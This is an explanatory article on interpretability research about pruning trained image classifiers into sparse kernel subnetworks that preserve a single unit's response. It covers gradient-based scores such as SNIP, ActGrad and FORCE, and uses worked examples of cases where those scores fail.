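# Extracting sparse subnetworks that preserve one unit's response to chosen inputs

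## What it means to isolate the part of a network behind one unit

Extracting a sparse subnetwork for one unit means deleting most of the connections in a trained neural network while preserving the behaviour of a single internal value on a chosen set of inputs. The technique belongs to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have many ways to find out what an internal value responds to, such as a car wheel in a photograph, but finding out which connections produce the response is harder. If a researcher can delete nine tenths of the connections leading to the value without changing its behaviour, there are far fewer connections left to study. Most of the discussion below relies on the version of the method in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022). That paper's results and most of the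 other direct evidence come from image classifiers, networks that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories.

### Layers, filters and kernels

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called its activations. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters. ReLU makes pruning less predictable because cutting one connection can switch a neuron off or on, whereas in a purely linear network it would only shift a sum.

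Networks for images arrange their activations in channels, each of which is a two-dimensional map with one value per position. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights across these maps. A filter is the set of weights that computes one output channel, and a kernel is the part of a filter that reads one input channel. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a textbook chapter, has a worked case with two input channels and windows of two by two weights. At the first position, one kernel turns its patch of the first channel into 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, the other turns its patch of the second channel into 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, and the filter outputs their sum, 56. Delete the second kernel and the output at that position drops to 19. In general, with \* for the sliding operation, a filter computes

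A_out = Σ_in (w_out,in \* A_in) + b_out

where each w_out,in is one kernel and b_out is the filter's bias. (The textbook uses "kernel" for the whole stack of weights. The narrower sense is that of Hamblin and colleagues, and it is the one that matters for pruning.)

The gradient of a value with respect to a weight is the rate at which the value changes when the weight changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every weight, so using gradients to guess which connections matter takes little compute.

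### One unit among many

The "unit" whose behaviour is to survive can be a neuron, the output of a convolutional filter, the score for a category, or a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of that layer's neurons. Directions are the general case. Training makes a layer's channels useful jointly, as the same textbook chapter points out, so the thing that detects edges may be some combination of channels and no single one of them. Hamblin and colleagues therefore write a unit's response to an input x as

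f(x) = F_l(x) · f̂

Here F_l(x) is the list of activations that the first l layers produce from x, f̂ is the direction, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. When f̂ has a one in one neuron's position and zeros everywhere else, f(x) is that neuron's activation.

F_l stands for all of the first l layers. In a network that runs strictly forward, layers after l cannot affect the unit, and if the unit is a single filter's output, neither can the other filters in its own layer. Everything else has to be included, because every filter in a standard convolutional layer has a kernel for every incoming channel. An edge detector in the first layer therefore connects to everything in the second, and through the second to everything in the third. A wheel unit and a snout unit in the fifth layer thus share all of their ancestors. Written out in full, their functions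 have almost the same list of weights, and nothing in the list marks which weights matter for detecting wheels. The functions are called entangled in this sense. Hamblin and colleagues hypothesize that training nonetheless leaves a sparse path through the network that computes nearly the same f(x).

### Circuits drawn by hand

The idea of tracing paths through a network owes much to the "Circuits" thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. Its opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges that connect them in the full network. Its examples came mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier. A car detector in one of the classifier's later layers responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Simpler curve detectors excite later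 curve detectors of similar orientation and inhibit those of the opposite orientation. Over several layers, separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other before a later neuron combines them.

These diagrams are persuasive, but they leave out most of the network. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that curve detectors also have a "long tail of smaller connections" to other features. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that they generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the small ones contributed.

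In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) had one partial check on the algorithm they had read off InceptionV1. They built artificial curve neurons that followed it, setting the weights by hand, and compared them with the natural neurons on synthetic curves. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is decent evidence that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence about the weights they had passed over, because a network built from scratch differs from the original with those weights removed, and synthetic curves are much tidier than photographs.

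Later work on a language model suggests that a weight's size is an unreliable guide to its importance. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* decomposes a one-layer transformer into the direct effects of its components on one another. The largest direct weight from the text fragment "IN" to the model's predictions favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other large weights in the same model were useful, so size was still somewhat informative. Because these weights are products of several matrices rather than single kernels, the finding is at most a warning for image classifiers.

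Hamblin and colleagues used the car diagram as an example of what was missing. They asked what justifies drawing these three kernels and ignoring all the other connections into the car unit, and how much of the unit's original pattern of activation would survive if the ignored connections were removed. They also pointed out that a diagram that builds a car from wheels and windows still leaves the wheel detector, one layer back, to be explained. Continuing the diagram back to the pixels would make it unreadable unless most of the connections could be removed.

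### The pruning problem

Both questions have answers if the diagram becomes a network that can be run. Call the trained network's parameters θ, the pruned network's parameters θ̄, and the target input set x₁, …, xₙ. Hamblin and colleagues ask for the θ̄ that minimises

Σᵢ | f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ̄; xᵢ) |

subject to ‖θ̄‖₀ ≤ κ, and θ̄ⱼ ∈ {θⱼ, 0} for every j.

The sum adds up the absolute differences between the unit's response in the pruned network and its response in the full network, over all target inputs. Taking absolute values prevents an overshoot on one image from cancelling an undershoot on another. The expression ‖θ̄‖₀ counts the nonzero parameters, and κ limits that number. Without this limit, the full network would be a trivial solution with zero error. The best subnetwork can also depend on the target inputs, which may be a broad sample of photographs or a handful of pictures of one kind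 of thing. The sum includes only the chosen unit's responses, so a subnetwork that preserves the wheel unit's responses may severely distort those of the snout unit.

The last condition requires each parameter either to keep its original value or to become zero. This rules out retraining, which is otherwise a routine part of pruning. Suppose a unit computes 2a + 2b from two earlier activations, a and b, that happen to be equal on every target input. Deleting b halves the response. Retraining would restore it exactly on those inputs by raising the weight on a from 2 to 4, but the original network never computed 4a, and the two networks would disagree on any input where a and b differed. Retraining can build a new computation inside the pruned network, and its success would then show what a small network can learn. Hamblin and colleagues wanted computations already latent in the original network.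 Under their constraint, the halved response counts as an error, and the solution has to either keep b or accept that error.

Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller or faster protect a different quantity, the loss, which measures how badly the whole network does at its task. They usually alternate between removing parameters and fine-tuning the rest, and they accept changes in how the network works internally as long as its accuracy holds. In convolutional networks they typically remove entire filters, because standard numerical libraries can run the resulting model efficiently. The formal problem is otherwise so similar that Hamblin and colleagues could borrow the engineers' techniques by replacing the loss with f.

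They pruned kernels rather than following the habit of removing whole filters. Filters are coarse units, since deleting one removes its whole output channel along with everything it read from the layer below. Individual weights are very fine units, since each describes only how one channel at one relative position affects another channel, and a diagram with an edge for each would be unreadable. A kernel is the small two-dimensional array of weights that joins one input channel to one output channel. Voss and colleagues could display it as a picture, and it corresponds to a single edge in the hand-drawn circuits, so pruning kernels yields the sort of diagram the earlier work had drawn by eye. Using kernels is still a choice, because any search for circuits must first settle on its smallest parts, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes. Each part is usually assumed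 to perform one operation, but a kernel that carries two kinds of information can only be kept or removed whole. The same formal problem applies to individual weights or entire filters, with θⱼ standing for whichever part one has picked.

Researchers usually report the kept fraction, the share of the connections leading to the unit that remain. The total includes only connections that can affect the unit. Otherwise a unit in an early layer would seem to have a very sparse subnetwork because most of the network comes after it. Reporting the kept fraction also avoids an ambiguity in the word "sparse". Hamblin and colleagues call a subnetwork "0.1 sparse" when it keeps 10% of the relevant kernels, whereas a network that keeps 10% of its connections is commonly called 90% sparse.

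### Too many subsets to try

Testing every subset of connections that fits the budget would solve the problem in principle but take far too long. Hamblin and colleagues drew an approximate subnetwork of just 13 kernels for a filter in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier. By their count, 12,864 kernels precede that filter, so there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them. A computer that tested a billion subsets every second would need more than 10²⁷ years. The search would take even longer if the budget were not fixed in advance or the unit were later in the network.

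Testing the kernels one at a time would take only 12,864 trials, but the individual effects would not sum to the effect of removing several kernels together. Removing kernels in the second layer changes the maps that third-layer kernels take as input, even though the remaining weights keep their values. Two kernels that carry the same information can also each look dispensable as long as the other is present. The difficulty is general, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for a minimal subgraph as an intractable combinatorial optimisation problem. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution. They either rank connections by a saliency score, which is a quick estimate of how much the unit's response would change if a connection were removed, or learn by gradient descent which connections to keep.

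Even with enough computing power to check every subnetwork, a search may find many that give the right response. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search of the last few layers of a model trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers are small enough to search this way, with three, three, three and one neurons, and the search found 3,209 valid circuits in them. A subnetwork that gives the right response is therefore not necessarily *the* mechanism, so fidelity needs to be distinguished from faithfulness. Fidelity is how closely the unit's response in the subnetwork matches its response in the full network. Faithfulness is whether the subnetwork produces that response by the same route as the full network, which high fidelity does not guarantee.

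## Scoring each connection by its effect on the unit

The most direct way to score a connection is to delete it, run the network again and measure how much the unit's response changes. Testing each of the 12,864 kernels ahead of the AlexNet filter that Hamblin and colleagues diagrammed would take about 25.7 million runs for a target set of 2,000 photographs. Researchers therefore estimate the change from a gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass per photograph.

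### From a deletion to a gradient

Give connection j a multiplier c_j that equals 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent, so that its effective weight is c_j · w_j. If every other connection stays in place, deleting this one changes the response to a given input by

Δf_j = f(c_j = 1) − f(c_j = 0)

The multiplier can also take values in between, so one can ask how fast f changes as c_j starts to fall from 1. Assuming that f keeps changing at that rate all the way down to 0 gives the first-order estimate

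Δf_j ≈ ∂f/∂c_j, evaluated at c_j = 1

Because c_j enters the network only through the product c_j · w_j, the chain rule turns this into a quantity that ordinary training software can supply:

∂f/∂c_j = w_j · ∂f/∂w_j

The gradient alone would be a poor score because it describes the effect of a small change in the weight, while deletion sets the weight to zero. Deleting a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 50 should change f by only about 0.5, while deleting a weight of 2 with a gradient of 1 should change it by about 2.

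In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, f is piecewise linear in each multiplier. The estimate is therefore exact unless the deletion switches some neuron on or off, and then it can be badly wrong. Suppose f = ReLU(u − v), with u = 3 and v = 2, so that f = 1. The estimated drop from deleting u is 3, but the real drop is 1 because ReLU cannot go below zero. If instead u = 2 and v = 3, the neuron outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so both connections score zero, even though deleting v would raise f from 0 to 2.

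This kind of estimate dates back to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky used it in *Skeletonization* to find which neurons a small network could do without. They defined a neuron's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. To approximate this, they put a multiplier on each neuron's output and took the negative of the error's derivative with respect to that multiplier. They also noted that the procedure would work for individual connections if each had its own multiplier.

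One of their tests shows that the approximation can be very rough and still be useful. A network had four inputs, of which only the first was needed to get every answer right, although the second and third were partly correlated with the answer. The weights on these three inputs were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, which makes the second and third look moderately important. Removing inputs one at a time gave a relevance of 5.36 for the first and almost zero for the rest. The derivative gave 0.46 for the first and values within 0.03 of zero for the rest. It underestimated the first input's relevance by a factor of more than ten but still singled out the right input, which is enough for a method that only ranks connections.

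Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, applied the estimate to single connections and ranked them by its absolute value. Mozer and Smolensky had kept the sign because they were looking for the neurons whose removal would hurt performance least, including any whose removal would lower the error. Lee and colleagues were pruning networks before training, so they wanted to keep any connection that strongly influenced the loss, in either direction, for training to adjust. Neither reason applies to preserving a unit in a trained network, but the absolute value still makes sense there because raising the unit's response by 2 distorts it as much as lowering it by 2.

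Hamblin and colleagues adapted the score by replacing the loss with the unit's response f. Differentiating the pruning error, the gap between the pruned and original responses, would not give a useful score. The gap is at its minimum, zero, while the network is intact, so any smooth measure of it, such as the squared difference, has a gradient of zero for every connection. Arora and Teuscher (2025) ran into this problem in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* when they tried to score weights by how well a pruned network matched its parent. They had to add a little random noise to the multipliers to get a usable gradient.

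Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on a task with 16 cases, in which one neuron handled a rule covering 15 cases and another handled the single exception. When they scored neurons by the derivative of the squared error, the rule neuron scored 0.029 and the exception neuron 0.033, even though the rule neuron mattered more. The network had learned the 15 ordinary cases so well that the derivative of their squared error was close to zero. With absolute error, the rule neuron scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17. Differentiating the unit's response f avoids this problem, because a correct output does not by itself make the slope of the response small.

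### Condensing a kernel into one number

A kernel contains several weights and produces an output at every position of a map, so there is more than one way to turn its effect into a single score. Hamblin and colleagues extended SNIP from weights to kernels by averaging over the K weights in the kernel:

S_SNIP = (1/K) Σₖ | wₖ · ∂f/∂wₖ |

A second score, ActGrad, starts from the kernel's output map. Let aₚ be the value that the kernel contributes at position p, before the filter adds its kernels' maps together, and let P be the number of positions. Then

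S_ActGrad = (1/P) Σₚ | aₚ · ∂f/∂aₚ |

The reasoning is the same as before, except that an activation is now set to zero instead. Hamblin and colleagues took the criterion from *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016), which derives it as a Taylor approximation to the change in the loss. Molchanov and colleagues adapted large networks to narrow tasks, such as telling bird species apart, and shrank them by alternating pruning with fine-tuning. In those networks, their criterion worked better than ranking by the size of the weights or activations.

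The two formulas look different, but they are closely related. Write xₚₖ for the input value that weight k multiplies when the kernel sits at position p. The kernel's output there is aₚ = Σₖ wₖ xₚₖ. Each weight acts at every position, so its gradient collects a term from each of them: ∂f/∂wₖ = Σₚ xₚₖ · ∂f/∂aₚ. Multiplying by wₖ and adding over the weights gives

Σₖ wₖ · ∂f/∂wₖ = Σₖ Σₚ wₖ xₚₖ · ∂f/∂aₚ = Σₚ aₚ · ∂f/∂aₚ

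Without the absolute values, SNIP and ActGrad have the same sum, which is the first-order estimate for deleting the whole kernel. The products wₖ xₚₖ · ∂f/∂aₚ form a grid with a column for each weight and a row for each position. SNIP sums each column before taking absolute values, so effects of opposite sign cancel across positions, whereas ActGrad sums each row first, so they cancel across weights.

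ActGrad and SNIP can each give a nonzero score to a kernel even when deleting it would leave f unchanged on the given input. Suppose a kernel with weights 1 and −1, which detects edges, is applied at two positions of a flat patch where every input is 2. Its output is zero at both positions, so ActGrad gives it a score of 0. If f is the sum of the two outputs, the column totals are 4 and −4, and SNIP gives it a score of 4. The reverse happens for a kernel with weights 1 and 1 on inputs of 1 if f is its output at the first position minus its output at the second. The row totals are 2 and −2, so ActGrad gives it a score of 2, while each column adds up to zero, so SNIP gives it a score of 0.

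The two scores also differ in how they average. Dividing by the number of weights or positions doesn't change the ranking within a layer, but it does affect comparisons between layers whose kernels or maps differ in size. In practice, these differences seem to matter little. The two scores performed about equally well in Hamblin and colleagues' experiments, and both did better than weight magnitude.

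The baseline score is magnitude, the mean of |w| over the kernel's weights. Hamblin and colleagues set it to zero for kernels that cannot affect the unit, but otherwise the score does not depend on the unit. Every kernel in the first four layers would get the same score for a wheel filter in the fifth layer as for a snout filter in that layer. The score also does not depend on the target input set, so it cannot yield one subnetwork for pictures of dogs and another for pictures of cars.

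Magnitude also fails in a simple case that Hamblin and colleagues use to motivate gradients. Suppose a connection with a weight of 5 feeds a filter, and the filter's only route to the unit is a connection with a weight of 0.01. Ranking by magnitude would remove the small weight and keep the large one, which then no longer affects the unit. The gradient of f with respect to the large weight includes the small weight as a factor, so the large connection's score is proportional to 5 × 0.01, its actual influence on the unit. A large weight may still be important to the network as a whole through other units.

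### What the score protects

Computing a gradient requires a single number, but a convolutional filter returns a map with a value at each position. To reduce the map to one number, Hamblin and colleagues summed its absolute values when the subnetwork was meant to reproduce the filter's behaviour on photographs in general, and took its highest activation when the subnetwork was meant to preserve the response to a particular kind of image patch.

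Choosing between the sum of the map and its peak can change the ranking of kernels a good deal. In a map of 13 by 13 positions with a peak of 20 at one position and a faint response of 0.5 at each of the other 168, the sum is 104, and the peak makes up about a fifth of it. A kernel that supplies half of every faint response accounts for 42, more than twice as much as a kernel that supplies the entire peak. If the researcher cares about the filter as a wheel detector, and the peak is where the wheel is, scoring by the sum mostly protects the response to the background. But the sum also includes positions where the filter's value is strongly negative before the ReLU, so it gives credit to kernels that inhibit the unit.

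Using the highest activation reverses these strengths and weaknesses. The gradient then starts from one position, so only the part of the image in that position's receptive field can affect the scores. A kernel that suppresses the filter's response to grass and sky may contribute nothing at the peak and score close to zero. Removing it would leave the peak intact, but the filter might start responding to grass. That is acceptable if the goal is to find which connections produce the response to this wheel, but it would be a serious fault in a subnetwork meant to reproduce the filter's responses to new photographs.

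To cover several inputs, Hamblin and colleagues add up the scores from each one:

S(θⱼ; x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ S(θⱼ; xᵢ)

The absolute values are taken before this sum, so a kernel that raises the response by 3 on one photograph and lowers it by 3 on another gets credit for both effects. Lee and colleagues instead average the loss over a batch of examples, differentiate the average and then take the absolute value, which lets opposite effects on different examples cancel. Summing absolute values better matches the pruning problem, whose error is summed in the same way.

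When raw scores are added, frequent small effects can outweigh rare large ones. A kernel that scores 0.01 on each of 2,000 photographs has a total of 20, while one that scores 10 on a single photograph and 0 on the rest has a total of 10. If the unit needs the second kernel to respond to a rare kind of object, that kernel may fall below the cut when scored on a broad sample of photographs, but it would rank near the top when scored on a target input set made up of such objects. Photographs on which the unit is very active also tend to carry more weight, since the scores are in the same units as f. The composition of the target input set therefore helps decide which connections survive, in addition to the set's use in testing the finished subnetwork.

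### When connections cancel

Once the connections have scores, the original pruning problem can be replaced with the much easier problem of maximizing the total score of the connections kept, up to the permitted number. The solution is to keep the highest-scoring connections. But this choice may not minimize the error in the unit's response, even when every individual score is perfect.

Suppose a unit computes

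f = 3h₁ + h₂ − h₃

from three earlier activations, and on the target input h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = h₃ = 2. The response is 0.3 + 2 − 2 = 0.3. The scores are 0.3 for the first connection and 2 for each of the others. These scores contain no approximation error, because f is linear: deleting any one connection changes the response by exactly its score. The table gives the response for every possible choice of connections.

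| Connections kept | Response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.3 | 0 |
| h₂ and h₃ | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 2.3 | 2 |
| h₁ and h₃ | −1.7 | 2 |
| h₁ only | 0.3 | 0 |
| h₂ only | 2 | 1.7 |
| h₃ only | −2 | 2.3 |
| none | 0 | 0.3 |

Keeping the two highest-ranked connections, h₂ and h₃, gives a response of 0 because they cancel each other, which is the same result as deleting every connection. Keeping only h₁, which has the lowest score, gives exactly 0.3. If only one connection is kept by rank, it is h₂ or h₃, and the error rises to 1.7 or 2.3, respectively.

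Taking absolute values discards the information needed to avoid this. The signed effects of h₂ and h₃ are +2 and −2, which add up to zero, so they correctly predict that deleting both connections will change nothing. Ranking by absolute value treats both connections as important, although each matters only while the other is present. Ranking by signed effect would also fail because it would put h₂ at the top and h₃ at the bottom, and keeping one without the other is the worst choice here.

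Whether the pair can be removed safely also depends on the target inputs. If they include an input on which h₂ = 2 and h₃ = 0, the full response to that input is 2.3, of which h₁ supplies only 0.3. The other 2.0 comes from the pair that seemed unnecessary.

Redundant connections cause the opposite error. Let f be the sum of two activations, capped at 1, which a network can build from ReLUs as f = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). If both activations equal 1, the response is 1. Deleting either connection leaves it at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. Both connections have a gradient of zero and rank below everything else in the network. Signed estimates don't help either, because the response falls only when both connections are deleted. Hamblin and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with FORCE, a method that removes connections in stages and recomputes the scores after each stage.

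Cancellation and redundancy are easy to construct on paper, but such examples don't show how much damage they do in networks of realistic size. Arora and Teuscher ran the most direct test. They object that first-order scores treat each weight on its own, although weights are strongly coupled. To test whether such scores do what they were designed to do, they pruned VGG-16, an image classifier, at its random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and measured each method by its own objective. SNIP is meant to find subnetworks that keep the loss close to its original value. GraSP, a related method, is meant to find subnetworks with large gradients, so that they train well.

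When few weights remained, both methods tended to do worse than lottery ticket rewinding, a slow procedure that repeatedly trains a network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to values from early in training. Rewinding does not aim at either objective. Keeping the largest weights also beat both methods in some cases. Arora and Teuscher's own method, Concrete Ticket Search, learns the whole subset together by gradient descent, and it did much better than the scores on nearly all the objectives they tried. One of those objectives was to keep every layer's activations close to those of the original network, which is the closest they came to preserving one unit's response.

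These experiments use networks that are untrained or only briefly trained. The paper doesn't show whether connections in a fully trained network cancel more or less often. Most of its results also measure accuracy after further training, which isn't allowed when pruning for a single unit. It prunes individual weights, while the work on units mostly prunes kernels. However, the scores fail on their own objectives even without further training, because first-order scores leave out interactions between weights. This explanation applies to any network with more than one layer.

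Arora and Teuscher found the scores' shortcomings more noticeable when less of the network remained, and interpretability researchers most want to study these small subnetworks. They concentrated on subnetworks with less than 2% of the weights in one classifier and less than 0.2% in another. Hamblin and colleagues' 13-kernel diagram keeps 0.1%. In subnetworks this small, a high rank is weak evidence that a connection belongs, so researchers have to run the subnetwork to see how well it reproduces the response.

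### Scores without gradients

Some of these errors come from the gradient and some come from judging connections one at a time. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, avoid the gradient but still judge connections one at a time. For image classifiers, they set one source neuron to zero and measure how far the value of a target neuron in the next layer falls. (In convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel.) They replace negative scores with zero and divide each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Because they actually turn the source neuron off, the measurement includes the effect of any ReLU that switches on or off as a result.

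This method requires an extra calculation for every source neuron, but each calculation runs only the next layer and gives the change in all of that layer's neurons. It still mutes one neuron at a time. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that this is a first-order approximation, used because testing every combination would take exponentially many trials. Two redundant neurons would both score zero here as well.

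Discarding negative values is also a problem when the goal is to preserve a response. In the example with three activations, muting h₁ lowers f by 0.3 and muting h₂ lowers it by 2, but muting h₃ raises it by 2. The scores become 0.13, 0.87 and 0. A subnetwork built from the two positive scores would respond with 2.3 instead of the original 0.3. Kwon and colleagues discard negative values to concentrate on positive relationships, which suits their goal of finding neurons that carry a common visual concept. But doing so would remove inhibitory connections like those Olah and colleagues described between the two dog-head pathways.

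They apply a second test for the same purpose. They found that a strong dependence can link neurons with no apparent meaning in common, so they also require the sets of images that most strongly activate the source and the target to overlap more than average. This makes the diagrams easier to read, but if the unit does depend on a neuron that responds to different images, leaving that neuron out makes the subnetwork less accurate.

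In the classifier ResNet-50, muting the neurons in the circuits that Kwon and colleagues found for an image lowered the average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Muting the same number of neurons outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. The circuits evidently contain neurons that the classifier needs, but this test does not show that the circuits alone could produce the response. Kwon and colleagues also removed or added connections in order of importance. In that test, an earlier method that multiplies activations by gradients, much as ActGrad does, separated important from unimportant connections slightly better than theirs. They value their method more for splitting the result into separate concepts.

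The cheapest alternative needs neither a gradient nor any muting. It multiplies the size of each weight by the total activity that arrives at it over the target inputs:

E = |w| · Σᵢ (input activity on xᵢ)

Computing this score takes a single forward pass per input. In *Activation-Energy Pruning for Spiking Neural Networks*, Bingham (2026) calls it activation energy and traces it to an earlier method, Fine-Pruning, which used it to fit conventional networks to a narrower range of inputs without labels. It improves on plain magnitude by giving a score of zero to a large weight that never receives input on the target set.

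What it leaves out is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer, where Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, broke the SNIP score into factors. For a weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and a single example, the score is proportional to

|xᵢ| · |vⱼ · σ′(hⱼ)| · |wᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the input, vⱼ is the hidden neuron's weight to the output, and σ′(hⱼ) is the slope of its activation function, which for a ReLU is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Plain magnitude uses only the last factor, and activity-weighted magnitude uses the first and last. Both omit the factor that measures how much the output depends on the hidden neuron.

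For connections that run directly into the chosen unit, activity-weighted magnitude gives the same scores as SNIP. In the example with three activations, these are 0.3, 2 and 2, so it also fails to rank the right connection first. Plain magnitude gives 3, 1 and 1, which happens to put that connection first. Further back, activity-weighted magnitude and SNIP diverge, because activity alone cannot distinguish a connection that contributes to the wheel unit from an equally active one that contributes to the snout unit. Activity-weighted magnitude can therefore adapt a subnetwork to a set of inputs, but it can adapt it to the unit only in the last layer before that unit.

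Bingham's own results come from spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. In one test, he pruned a classifier of ten handwritten digits for use on only three of them. After he removed 80% of the weights according to activation energy, accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.2% for the original network. With SNIP, accuracy fell nearly to chance once 20% of the weights were gone. A pulse has no useful slope, so spiking networks require a smooth substitute for the gradient. Bingham attributes SNIP's failure to this substitute and acknowledges that a different one might have helped. But accuracy also collapsed in the same tests under magnitude pruning, which uses no gradient, so the substitute cannot be the whole explanation.

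## Turning scores into a working subnetwork

To build a subnetwork from the kernel scores, Hamblin and colleagues first set aside the kernels that cannot reach the unit. They rank the rest by their scores summed over the target inputs, keep the top κ and set the others to zero. They then run the pruned network and compare the unit's responses with the original ones. The ranking is the same for every value of κ, so each smaller subnetwork is contained in the larger ones. They built subnetworks of 13 sizes, from 99% of the kernels down to 0.1%.

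Researchers need the final run because the highest-scoring kernels may not give the smallest error, as the example of the cancelling connections showed. The error also depends on several choices that the basic recipe leaves open.

### Removing kernels all at once or in steps

One-shot removal takes scores from the intact network and uses them to choose a network with perhaps a hundredth of the kernels. FORCE, short for foresight connection sensitivity, looks instead for kernels that score highly in the final, sparse network. This is circular, because nobody knows the sparse network until the scores have selected it. To get around the problem, de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, remove connections in small steps and recompute the scores after each one. If the network starts with m connections and should end with k after T steps, the number remaining after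 step t is

k_t = exp{α log k + (1 − α) log m}, with α = t/T

This is the same as m · (k/m)^(t/T), so each step keeps a fixed share of whatever is left. Going from 10,000 kernels to 100 in ten steps means keeping about 63% each time:

10,000 → 6,310 → 3,981 → 2,512 → 1,585 → 1,000 → 631 → 398 → 251 → 158 → 100

The first step removes 3,690 kernels and the last removes 58. Hamblin and colleagues copy the formula but describe k_t as the number of kernels "masked". This must be a mistake, because the formula gives 10,000 at t = 0, before any kernels are removed, and de Jorge and colleagues define k as the number of parameters kept.

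Rescoring after each cut can reveal redundancy that a single ranking misses. Take the capped sum from the previous section, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂), with two target inputs. On the first, both activations are 0.8, so the cap holds f at 1 and both connections have zero gradient. On the second, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.2, so f is 0.7. The total scores are therefore 0.5 for h₁ and 0.2 for h₂, and a severe one-shot cut might remove both. If an early step removes only h₂, the cap no longer applies to either input, and the score of h₁ rises to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which makes h₁ much more likely to survive the next cut.

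Recomputing the scores after each removal does not solve the problem of cancellation. In the earlier example, f = 3h₁ + h₂ − h₃, the response is a plain sum, so removing one connection leaves the gradients of the others unchanged. The scores stay at 0.3, 2 and 2, and pruning still removes h₁ first, although it is the only connection that could have reproduced the response by itself.

De Jorge and colleagues tested two versions of stepwise removal. Iterative SNIP removes connections permanently. FORCE sets them to zero but keeps computing how the output would respond if they were restored, so a later step can bring them back. Suppose the only target input is the one with both activations at 0.8. Both connections score zero, so the first step removes them. The response then drops to 0, the cap no longer applies, and each connection scores 0.8. FORCE can now restore both, which Iterative SNIP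 cannot, but they then score zero again and the next step removes them. Whether they are in the final subnetwork therefore depends on when the steps stop.

In real networks, removal and recovery seem to settle down. De Jorge and colleagues saw a lot of both early on, followed by a rapid decline. They also found that Iterative SNIP was the safer choice when they were limited to a few steps. Their main tests on small photographs used 300 steps, while Hamblin and colleagues used ten. Reaching a kept fraction of 0.001 in ten steps means halving the network at each step, but the method relies on small changes between steps.

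Rescoring can also move the subnetwork's response away from the original, because each new score estimates the change from the latest pruned network rather than from the full one. Suppose the unit's original response is 10 and the early steps have lowered it to 7. Removing kernel A would raise the response to 9, so A scores 2. Removing kernel B would lower it to 6.9, so B scores 0.1. The next step removes B because its score is lower, even though removing A would repair most of the damage. Hamblin and colleagues warn that such a chain of approximations could diverge from the unit's original response. This concern did not apply to de Jorge and colleagues, who were pruning untrained networks and wanted the result to train well.

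For that purpose, the stepwise methods did much better than one-shot SNIP. With 0.5% of the weights left, they reached about 90% accuracy on a ten-category task, while one-shot SNIP's subnetworks stayed at 10%, which is chance. Some of this advantage came from using more images, however. In a comparison with 1% of the weights left, scoring on many batches of images instead of one raised one-shot SNIP's accuracy from 10% to almost 90%. Hamblin and colleagues already summed their scores over 2,000 photographs, which may help explain why FORCE preserved their units' responses no better than the one-shot scores did. FORCE also needs more computation. Its schedule depends on the final budget, so covering 13 budgets in ten steps each takes 130 rounds of scoring instead of one.

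### Comparing scores from different layers

Putting all the kernels in one list assumes that a score of 2 in the first layer means the same as a score of 2 in the fifth. Every score estimates a change in the same response, but averaging over weights or positions puts the layers on different scales. Gradients can also grow or shrink systematically on their way back through the network. Hamblin and colleagues therefore tried rescaling the scores within each layer so that they run from 0 to 1 (min-max normalisation):

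S′ = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

Suppose one layer has four kernels with scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the next has four with 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the budget is four kernels. The network-wide ranking keeps all four kernels in the first of these layers and none in the second, so no signal from the image reaches the unit. After rescaling, both layers have scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and each keeps its top two kernels. The drawback is that kernels with raw scores of 0.8 and 0.6 replace kernels with raw scores of 4 and 2.

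Rescaling cancels any constant factor by which scores differ between layers, and it keeps the top kernel in every layer as long as the budget is at least the number of layers. But it is sensitive to outliers. Scores of 100, 5, 5 and 0 become 1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, so one kernel with a very high score can cause the rest of its layer to be pruned.

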